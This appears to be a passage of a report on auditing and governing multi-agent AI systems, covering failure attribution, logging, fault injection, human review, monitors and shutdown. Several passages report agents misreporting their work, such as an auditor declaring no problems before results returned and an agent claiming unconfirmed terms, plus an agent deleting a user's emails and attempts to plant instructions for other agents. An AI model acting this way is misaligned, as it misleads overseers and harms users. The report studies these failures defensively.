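Here k is the smallest number of other steps the auditor must change before correcting this one would prevent the failure. In the first version of the example, k is 0 for the reading agent, so it is fully responsible. In the second version, k is 1 for both mistakes, so each has a responsibility of one half.

*AUDITA* (2026) combines this measure with a test of whether the agent breached a duty, so an agent that did nothing wrong isn't blamed. On mathematics problems with planted errors, its responsibility scores were off by 0.170, compared with 0.408 for methods that examine one step at a time and 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. Some of that advantage comes from the study defining the true scores in the same way. This version of the method could also look up the correct answers, which a company investigating a real failure may not have.

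### Rerunning the agents

An auditor can test a suspected cause by changing a step and running the rest again. One rerun proves little, because agents can act differently each time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore reruns a step and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. Suppose the team in the first example succeeds in 9 of 10 reruns with the right cap and in 2 of 10 with the wrong one. The wrong cap made failure more likely, but not certain.

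Reruns need a saved copy of the system's state at the chosen step, and *DoVer* (2025) reports that adding such checkpoints to existing systems took considerable engineering. They also need a safe copy of the tools, or the email agent would write to the client again.

### When people disagree about the cause

Suppose the reporting agent also had to check the budget against the contract. Under the counterfactual test, the reading agent still made the decisive error. But *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would attribute the failure to the reporting agent, because the team could still have recovered until the check failed. A company that wants to prevent a repeat needs to know both where the error began and which safeguard didn't work.

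Some failures have no wrong action to correct. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined 596 failures by single agents in simulated airline and retail customer service. Only 66 (11%) contained an action that made the goal impossible to reach. In the rest, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person when it could still have finished the job. The share of failures with such an action ranged from 0% to 87% across models and tasks, so 11% is not a general rate.

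Experts can also disagree about what the agents should have done. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts separately marked every step they thought had contributed to each of 289 failures. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts that it started by writing code.

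More specific instructions seem to help auditors agree. The experts in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had to find the earliest mistake responsible for each failure. They agreed almost perfectly on customer-service runs that averaged 29 steps (κ = 0.91) and less well on coding runs that averaged 120 steps (κ = 0.67). A company should therefore tell its auditors which question to answer, though their agreement won't prove that it was the right question.

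### How well software names the agent and the step

Experts in the study by In and colleagues needed about half an hour for each of the longer traces, which averaged 33 steps. At that rate, a thousand failures would take 500 hours, so researchers have tried to automate the work.

The best-known test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by agent teams. People designed some of the teams, and software assembled the others. For each run, annotators identified the responsible agent and the step where the decisive error occurred. The study tested three ways of using a language model as the auditor. The model could read the whole trace at once, read one step at a time until it found the decisive error, or narrow the search by repeatedly choosing the half of the remaining trace that contained the error.

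The results were poor. According to Naagarajan and Streif, the original study identified the right step in 25.5% of runs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other. In runs by human-designed agent teams, always choosing the last step would have been right 12% of the time.

Newer methods are much better. Deng and colleagues compared theirs, called DeFA, with the original three, using the language model GLM-5.2 for all of them:

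| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DeFA first maps which steps use the results of earlier ones. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and what they affected, and chooses the decisive error among them. This helps mainly with finding the exact step, since reading the whole trace at once gets within three steps of it almost as often. Another method, from *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), was similarly accurate, identifying the correct agent 72.3% of the time and the correct step 50.0% of the time.

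A method that identifies the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases could still help an engineer decide where to start looking, but it is not accurate enough to settle which supplier should pay.

Scores are higher on *Who&When Pro*, a successor with 12,326 failures. To make each failure, its creators replayed the start of a successful run exactly and then planted an error, so they knew where the failure began. On 300 of its text traces, DeFA identified the right step 80.3% of the time, and the right agent in 85.4% of the runs where agent identification was tested.

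However, planted errors may be a poor guide to real ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to recognise decisive steps from their words and letter sequences. It found the exact step in 90.9% of planted failures, but in only 27.1% of natural failures when it was trained and tested on those instead. The natural traces were longer, averaging about 27 steps compared with about six records in the planted ones, so the program had more steps to choose from. Planted errors may also have telltale wording that such a program can learn.

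High scores can also come from how people label failures. When an agent gives up, annotators may label its last step as decisive by convention. On three of Naagarajan and Streif's sets of failures, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, without reading the trace. A company considering an attribution tool should ask how much more accurate it is than this rule.

### An AI auditor for company workflows

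Ma and colleagues tested an AI auditor on traces from their five simulated workflows. The auditor ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and received the messages, tool calls and results, along with the company's policies and permissions. It did not receive the simulation's code or any labels that would reveal the answer.

Of the 100 traces, 44 contained the failure the workflow was designed to test, and the auditor found all 44. For each finding, it had to state where the agents' work met, how the failure developed, which rule it broke and what should change. It also had to cite numbered steps with exact quotations, which a program checked.

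| Auditor | Target failures found (of 44) | Findings with traceable citations | Other traces with findings (of 56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, strict format | 44 | 80 of 81 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, free text | 44 | 42 of 87 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, strict format | 44 | 83 of 85 | 28 |
| Kimi K2.6, strict format | 41 | 70 of 73 | 22 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning, strict format | 18 | 21 of 28 | 10 |

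The strict format made the findings easier to check, but GPT-5.6 Sol found the same failures without it. Grok's reports were nearly always in the right format, but it often sent commands to inspect the trace and then reported no problems before the results came back. A company that checked only the format would have missed this.

The findings on the other 56 traces could still be correct. Those traces lacked the failure that Ma and colleagues were testing for, but they could contain others. In one, a human resources agent sent the assistant a meaningless fragment of data, and the assistant told an employee that the agent had confirmed a colleague's move to another team. A second AI model reviewed the findings on these traces and judged all of them well supported. But the experiment had no traces known to be free of problems, so it can't show how often the auditor would wrongly blame an agent.

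The auditor also examined 100 traces from Cemri and colleagues' collection. It reported one problem in each of 29 traces and none in the other 71. Every citation was traceable, but Ma and colleagues didn't compare the findings with a list of known failures, so nobody knows how many the auditor missed.

### What a traceable citation proves

In these tests, a traceable citation means that the cited step exists and contains the quoted words. A person can go straight to the passage instead of searching the whole trace, but still has to judge whether it supports the conclusion.

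Suppose an auditor says that the records agent ignored Maya's permissions, and cites the step where it wrote that Tom was having cancer treatment. The quotation is accurate, but the conclusion is wrong because the assistant never passed on her permissions. The auditor can't quote the evidence for this, because it is something left out of an earlier message. Ma and colleagues therefore assess separately whether the cited steps establish the failure and its cause.

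The trace itself can also be wrong. In one of the compensation runs, an escalation agent handed a case to the billing agent but then wrote the final reply and closed a ticket itself. The system recorded the billing agent as the sender and attributed the missed target to it. An auditor could cite that record accurately and still blame the wrong agent.

### What to record

Many logs contain only what the agents wrote. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the failures in Who&When. They tested an AI auditor on 220 failures from three agent systems. With the full traces, it named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the auditor rerun parts of the work raised its accuracy on steps only from 30% to 33%, so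 better records helped more than reruns.

A useful record for Tom's case would contain the following:

| What to record | Example | What an auditor could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Each agent's model, settings and software that day | Whether supplier B had changed its agent |
| Instructions | Maya's request and each agent's standing instructions | Whether the records agent had orders to withhold diagnoses |
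| Permissions | What Maya, each agent and the task allowed | Whether anything enforced Maya's limits |
| Messages | The full text, sender and recipient, and the rest of the recipient's input | Whether the email agent could tell that the information was confidential |
| Tool results | The database request and the fields that came back | Whether the diagnosis came from the file or the agent invented it |
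| Approvals | Who approved the email, when, and what they saw | Whether a person had read the sentence about Tom |
| Task links | A number connecting each task to the one that started it | Which request led to the email |

The task links matter most when several agents work at once, because the order of messages doesn't show which agent was answering which. All 100 outside traces that Ma and colleagues examined had at least one step with no stated recipient. In their own workflows, giving the auditor a map of which agents, tools and documents had interacted reduced the text it processed by 22%, and it still found all 44 failures.

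The company should also keep the policies that were available at the time, even if no agent opened them. Otherwise, an auditor can't tell an agent that lacked a rule from one that never looked it up.

Software outside the agents' control should write the record, so an agent can't alter the evidence of its own actions. Naagarajan and Streif recommend that the record include alerts from any software that monitors the agents. Otherwise, somebody could use the alerts to find failed runs and quietly delete those runs.

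### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

If an auditor asks the records agent why it revealed the diagnosis, the model will generate a new explanation from whatever text it receives with the question. The explanation may be plausible but have nothing to do with what produced the action.

Explanations that agents write at the time can be wrong too. In one of Ma and colleagues' compensation runs, an agent wrote that a customer's special terms were "confirmed still active" just after the account lookup had returned no records. Cemri and colleagues found that one of the most common failures was agents acting against their own stated reasoning. An auditor can use an explanation as a lead, but should test it against tool results or with a rerun.

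### Privacy, trade secrets and split logs

A complete record of Tom's case would contain his diagnosis, and everyone who investigated the leak could read it. Naagarajan and Streif note that monitoring real logs requires data-protection measures, including people's rights to see and delete their data. But deletion can destroy evidence that Tom might need to claim compensation.

The company could reduce this problem by having the ordinary log record only that the database returned the field "reason for absence". It could keep the field's contents in a separate store that few people can open and delete them after a fixed period. The ordinary log would still show that the agent had received information Maya wasn't allowed to see. But without the contents, an auditor couldn't rerun the agents exactly or check what they wrote about Tom.

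Suppliers may also refuse to reveal their agents' instructions or software, which they regard as trade secrets. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that withholding them would make attribution much less accurate. A compromise is to let an independent auditor read the material in confidence. Whenever a supplier creates a log, it could also give its customer a hash, which is a short code calculated from the log's text. Any later change to the text would almost certainly produce a different code, so the customer could detect tampering but couldn't tell whether the original log was complete.

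Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures beyond any single organisation's controls. When several firms are involved, each may also have only part of the trace. In Tom's case, each supplier's log might show only what its own agent did. If supplier B's agent answers thousands of queries a day, matching the entries could be difficult without a task number that all three suppliers record.

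The company can require that number in its contracts, along with a minimum period for keeping logs and a duty to hand them over after an incident. It has to do this before anything goes wrong. If supplier B deletes its logs after 30 days and Tom complains after 60, the company may never find out whether a change to the records agent caused the leak.

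## What can an organisation test, oversee and stop, and where does its reach end?

Testing can reveal some failures before release, oversight can stop others while the agents are working, and good records help an organisation explain a failure afterwards. How much of this an organisation can do alone depends on who controls the other agents.

### Three settings

In an August 2026 study prepared by the Gradient Institute for Australia's AI Safety Institute, Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum rules that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents under rules they have agreed or a platform sets. In an open environment, agents interact without a common authority, and shared standards are voluntary.

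The claim for the burst kitchen pipe could involve all three. At first, the insurer runs an intake agent, an assessment agent and a payment agent. It can rewrite their instructions, read every message and switch them all off.

The insurer then joins a platform where approved builders' agents send estimates and book repairs. It can't stop those agents or see their instructions. Agents from different companies may use the same word differently. Suppose the insurer's agent marks the job "authorised", meaning the builder may inspect the kitchen, and the builder's agent orders £3,000 of cabinets. The insurer can't cancel that order itself. It needs the platform to have defined "authorised" beforehand or to allow a cancellation period.

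Finally, the insurer lets its agent hire any builder it finds on the internet. No platform can suspend a dishonest builder's agent, and good reviews may be worthless, because a hundred agents that recommend a builder could all belong to that builder. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 agents each.

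| What the insurer wants to do | It runs every agent | Builders' agents join under shared rules | Unknown agents take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change instructions or permissions | Any agent | Its own agents | Its own agents |
| Read what the agents did | Everything | Its own records, and any that the rules make others share | Its own records |
| Test the whole system | Yes | If the others take part | Only with simulated outsiders |
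| Stop an agent | Any agent | Its own agents; the platform may suspend others | Its own agents; it can also block a connection |
| Reverse an action | Often, until money or a message leaves the company | Through a cancellation period or dispute process | Rarely, short of going to court |
| Find out whom an agent works for | Yes | If the platform verifies it | Often not |

### When a customer's agent enters unnoticed

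An insurer that never deals with builders' agents can still lose control of part of the system. A customer might ask a personal agent, such as OpenClaw, to file a claim through the ordinary web form. The insurer sees a normal claim, but an agent it doesn't govern has joined the workflow. Reid and colleagues treat this as federated governance if the customer has signed in and will reliably follow the insurer's terms, and as an open environment otherwise. They say an organisation's own deployment decisions determine which setting it is in, but here the customer decided to use the agent.

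This matters because the insurer designed and tested its system for people. A person whose claim fails might try once more, while an agent could reword the claim 50 times overnight. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting an invalid claim approved, the chance of at least one approval would be about 64%.

The insurer can ask agents to identify themselves but can't force them to, and capable agents increasingly solve the puzzles that websites use to check that a visitor is human. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a figure from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and found no verified disclosure of identity in 97.7% of the agent sessions it considered legitimate. The company benefits if the problem looks large, and the figure depends on its own method of recognising agents.

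The safest controls therefore work no matter who is on the other side. The insurer can count attempts per policy instead of per conversation, and make sure its agents never treat text in an uploaded document as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber security agency, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it. A business can prevent this kind of harm without detecting agents, by not letting one customer's account change another customer's place on the list.

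### Why testing each agent doesn't test the system

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warned in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that agents that are each safe on their own may not be safe together. Suppose the intake agent writes "no vacancy reported" when a customer hasn't said whether the house was empty. This is accurate, so the agent passes its tests. The assessment agent also passes, because in its tests the phrase always referred to customers who had answered the question. When the two agents work together, the assessment agent takes the phrase to mean that the house was occupied, so they pay claims that the policy excludes.

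To find this fault, the insurer has to run the whole workflow with the models, instructions and permissions it plans to use, but with a payment system that moves no money. It can start with old claims whose correct outcome it knows, and run each one several times.

The test also needs simulated partners, such as a customer who gives the facts in three messages and later corrects a date, a customer's agent that keeps resubmitting a rejected claim, and a builder's agent that treats "authorised" as an order. Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation with nothing better can use copies of its own agent. But copies are likely to interpret "authorised" the same way as the original, so the test could miss the misunderstanding that a real builder's agent would cause.

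Under federated governance, the platform can require its members to test their agents together in a shared environment. In an open environment, the insurer can test only against outsiders it has imagined, including hostile ones. These tests can become outdated as new agents arrive and others change their strategies.

### Breaking the workflow on purpose

Old claims mostly show what happens when the system's parts work. Testers can also inject faults, such as a late reply, a missing message, a damaged file or two tools that contradict each other. They then check whether the workflow recovers, stops or carries on with a wrong result.

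In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in more than 29,000 runs of agent teams on 100 tasks, including online shopping, software repairs and office work. They intercepted messages between agents and delayed, removed or altered them. In the main experiment, the fault reached its target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those runs failed.

Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent, meaning that the workflow continued without any immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when a message arrived readable but with part of its content missing. No failure was silent when the final handover of evidence came late or not at all. An insurer that tests only for lost connections would therefore miss the kind of fault that is hardest to notice, so its tests should also delete single facts from messages that otherwise look complete.

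Recovery depended on whether the agents could get the information again. In one group of 110 runs on administrative tasks, the result of a tool call went missing. The agents later received another table of results in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The 28 runs in which they received no other table all failed.

A second route for information helped too. Teams that passed everything along a single chain succeeded in 3.3% of the runs with faults, compared with 53.0% for teams whose worker agent also sent its evidence directly to the deciding agent. But Zhou and colleagues left the direct route undamaged, so the comparison shows the value of a backup rather than the merits of a particular layout. They also counted some correct answers as failures because the supporting evidence hadn't arrived, so the failure rates overstate how often the answers were wrong.

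Changing the model rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of the failed runs, while adding the direct route rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. All three models were fairly small or inexpensive, so a frontier model might do better, but it still couldn't use a fact that never reached it.

Tools for such tests are still basic. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes one that disturbs messages between agents and calls to models and tools. It records matching traces of normal and disturbed runs, but users have to compare them themselves.

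### Releasing the system in stages

After these tests, the insurer could let the agents process real claims while staff make every decision. It could then let them pay claims under £500, at first with a person's approval and later without it, and raise the limit as evidence accumulates. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance advise organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks.

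Each stage has to cover many claims to reveal rare errors. If the agents handle 300 claims without a serious mistake, the true error rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 100 serious mistakes in 10,000 claims. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with similar confidence would take about 30,000 claims without a serious mistake. The payment limit limits the cost of each mistake while the insurer collects this evidence.

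### How many people would it take to watch the agents?

Suppose the insurer grows to 200 agents, each taking 30 actions an hour, for a total of 6,000 actions an hour. If a person needs two minutes to review each action, reviewing them all takes 200 hours of work every hour. The insurer would need 200 reviewers working without breaks, one for each agent.

Checking a random 1% of actions takes only two reviewers, but they have only a 1% chance of seeing any given bad action. Random checks are better at finding mistakes that recur. If each of the 200 agents makes the same mistake once an hour, there is an 87% chance that the first hour's sample includes at least one instance, but the agents will have made the mistake 200 times by the end of that hour.

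**Review by risk** is more efficient. Suppose software flags every rejection, large payment and unusual message to an outsider for human review, and these make up 3% of actions. Six reviewers can check them all before they take effect. If the flagged actions include 90% of the harmful ones, six people see nearly as many harmful actions as 200 people reviewing everything would. But the software may misjudge the risk. The burst-pipe claim looked straightforward because the intake agent had left out a crucial fact. The insurer should therefore keep checking a random 1% of the remaining actions, which takes two more people.

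Reviewers also miss errors. Reid and colleagues explain that people come to trust automated results too much, and that repeated approval requests wear down their attention until they approve by reflex. An organisation can measure how much reviewers miss by planting errors. If they catch 30 of 50 planted errors in a busy week but 45 when they have plenty of time, the workload probably explains 15 of the 20 they missed. The insurer should then slow the agents down or add reviewers. Letting staff decide some claims themselves also helps them keep the skills they need for reviewing.

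Software can check every action as fast as the agents act. Martin reports that in the 1,000-agent Fermat run, a classifier examined every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed all the actions afterwards. For the insurer, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions would produce about 60 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy two reviewers.

### Automatic limits and stopping

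An automatic limit, often called a circuit breaker, stops the agents when a total gets too high. It works without detecting the mistake itself, so it can contain failures nobody foresaw.

Suppose the agents normally pay out £240,000 an hour, and a fault doubles the rate. A limit of £300,000 an hour would stop them after about 38 minutes, by which time they would have overpaid by £150,000. A limit of £30,000 in any five minutes would stop them in under four minutes, after they had overpaid by about £15,000. The shorter limit would sometimes halt the agents on an ordinary busy morning. Neither limit would stop the agents if they paid the usual amount to the wrong people.

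Shutting down an orchestrator may not stop the other agents it has started. Reid and colleagues recommend that the shutdown pass down to every agent the orchestrator started, that each agent expire after a set time, and that the platform cap how many can run at once. The insurer should also be able to cut off the agents' access to the payment system, in case the shutdown fails to reach one of them.

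A stop also leaves work half done. An agent may have approved a claim but not told the customer, or booked a builder without recording the booking. The insurer can restore its own files from a saved copy, but it can't unsend an email or take back money on its own authority. Holding each payment for an hour would make many mistakes reversible. The insurer also needs staff who can take over urgent claims while the agents are off, and it should practise the whole procedure.

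The insurer's stop button doesn't work on other companies' agents. The insurer can disconnect from a builder's agent, but the order for the cabinets still stands. In an open environment, many operators would have to act together to stop a fault that spreads between platforms, and Reid and colleagues found no body that had brought them together to plan for this. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted everyone's business.

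### Can an organisation manage agents like employees?

Organisations have long managed people who make mistakes or act dishonestly, and many of their methods suit agents. Separation of duties means the agent that approves a claim can't also pay it. Least permission means the intake agent has no access to the bank account. In a supplier check, the organisation looks at who made an agent before giving it access to customers' data. As with staff, somebody has to be responsible for each agent and for the process as a whole.

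The comparison fails in three ways, the first of which is speed. A clerk who misunderstands a new rule might mishandle 20 claims before a manager notices at the end of the day, while the 200 agents take 1,000 actions in ten minutes. A rule such as "ask your supervisor if anything looks odd" works only if the supervisor can keep up.

Agents can also be identical copies. All 200 copies of an agent may misread an ambiguous clause in the same way, which 200 clerks wouldn't do. This also weakens separation of duties, because a forged invoice that deceives the approving agent may deceive the paying agent too. At least one of the two checks should come from a person or an ordinary program. One advantage of copies is that the insurer can correct all 200 at once instead of retraining each clerk.

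Agents also have no job, reputation or freedom to lose. Fear of losing these may be part of why clerks avoid fraud or report doubtful claims. An agent may not know the company's standards of conduct unless its instructions include them. Organisations therefore have to rely more on making harmful actions impossible and less on punishing them afterwards.

Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of treating an agent like an apprentice, giving it more freedom as it builds up a good record. This resembles staged release, but unlike an apprentice, an agent may not stay the same, because its supplier can replace its model.

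### How prepared are organisations?

ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security specialists, ran the largest of the 2026 surveys, polling more than 3,400 people in technology auditing, security and related fields. In its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 56% did not know how long their organisation would need to halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32%, according to an ISACA preview, thought it would take up to an hour, in which time the insurer's agents would take 6,000 actions.

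In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. In the preview, 36% said people approved most AI actions beforehand, and 20% did not know how people oversaw AI decisions.

These answers cover AI systems in general, many of which are probably simpler than agent teams. Someone who doesn't know how quickly their company could halt an AI system may also have a colleague who does. ISACA sells AI training, though it has less to gain from alarming results than a company that sells security software. The poll is good evidence that many people who would be expected to know the halting procedure don't, but weaker evidence of how many organisations lack one.

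A regulator's findings support this. APRA, which supervises Australia's banks, insurers and pension funds, reviewed how large institutions were using AI in late 2025 and concluded in April 2026 that their governance, risk management and assurance weren't keeping pace with adoption. IDM's *APRA Threatens Action Over AI Governance Failures* (2026) quotes APRA's criticism that firms relied on "point in time and sample-based assurance methods" for systems that change over time. This is stronger evidence than a poll because APRA examined the firms itself, but it covers one industry in one country.

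Vendor surveys report more dramatic findings. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), a press release about research supported by the data-security company Rubrik, states that 98% of organisations have had a disruptive incident involving an agent. The figure may depend on a broad definition of "disruptive", and Rubrik benefits if companies worry about agents. Stojan reports that in another compilation, 68% of organisations couldn't reliably distinguish agents' activity from people's in their logs. That compilation draws on vendor-sponsored surveys with different methods, so the exact figure means little.

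Documented incidents are more concrete but are weak evidence of how common failures are. In 2026 Meta's alignment director publicly described watching an OpenClaw agent delete all her emails. On Moltbook, researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents, though these did not necessarily succeed. Reid and colleagues point out that the public mostly hears about dramatic failures, while companies keep quieter ones to themselves. A firm therefore can't estimate its own risk from the news.

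### Using fewer agents

An organisation can also reduce what it has to control by using fewer agents. n agents form n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 200 agents form 19,900 pairs and 20 agents form 190. Most pairs may never interact, but somebody has to establish which ones can. Reid and colleagues recommend asking whether a task needs an autonomous agent at all, and the Australian Signals Directorate suggests considering whether the organisation could simply drop a low-value process.

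For many claims, the insurer could use a fixed workflow, in which an ordinary program decides the order of the steps:

1. The program checks that the policy was active.
2. A language model finds the date of the damage, the amount and whether the house was empty, and quotes the passage that supports each answer.
3. The program applies the 30-day rule and sends the claim to a person if a fact is missing.
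4. A person decides large or disputed claims, and the program pays the rest.

The model can still misread a date, but it can't skip a check, hire a builder or start another agent. A customer's agent can also influence less, because it can't persuade the program to ignore the 30-day rule. Testing is easier too, since the insurer knows every route a claim can take.

If one step needs more flexibility, the insurer can use a single agent for that step and leave the rest fixed. For example, the agent might search old correspondence to find out when the customer moved out. It could be allowed to read files but not to change them or make payments.

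A fixed workflow handles unusual claims badly. If 1,000 claims arrive each day and a fifth don't fit the workflow, staff have to deal with 200 of them. An agent could take on some of these, starting with the claims where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse.
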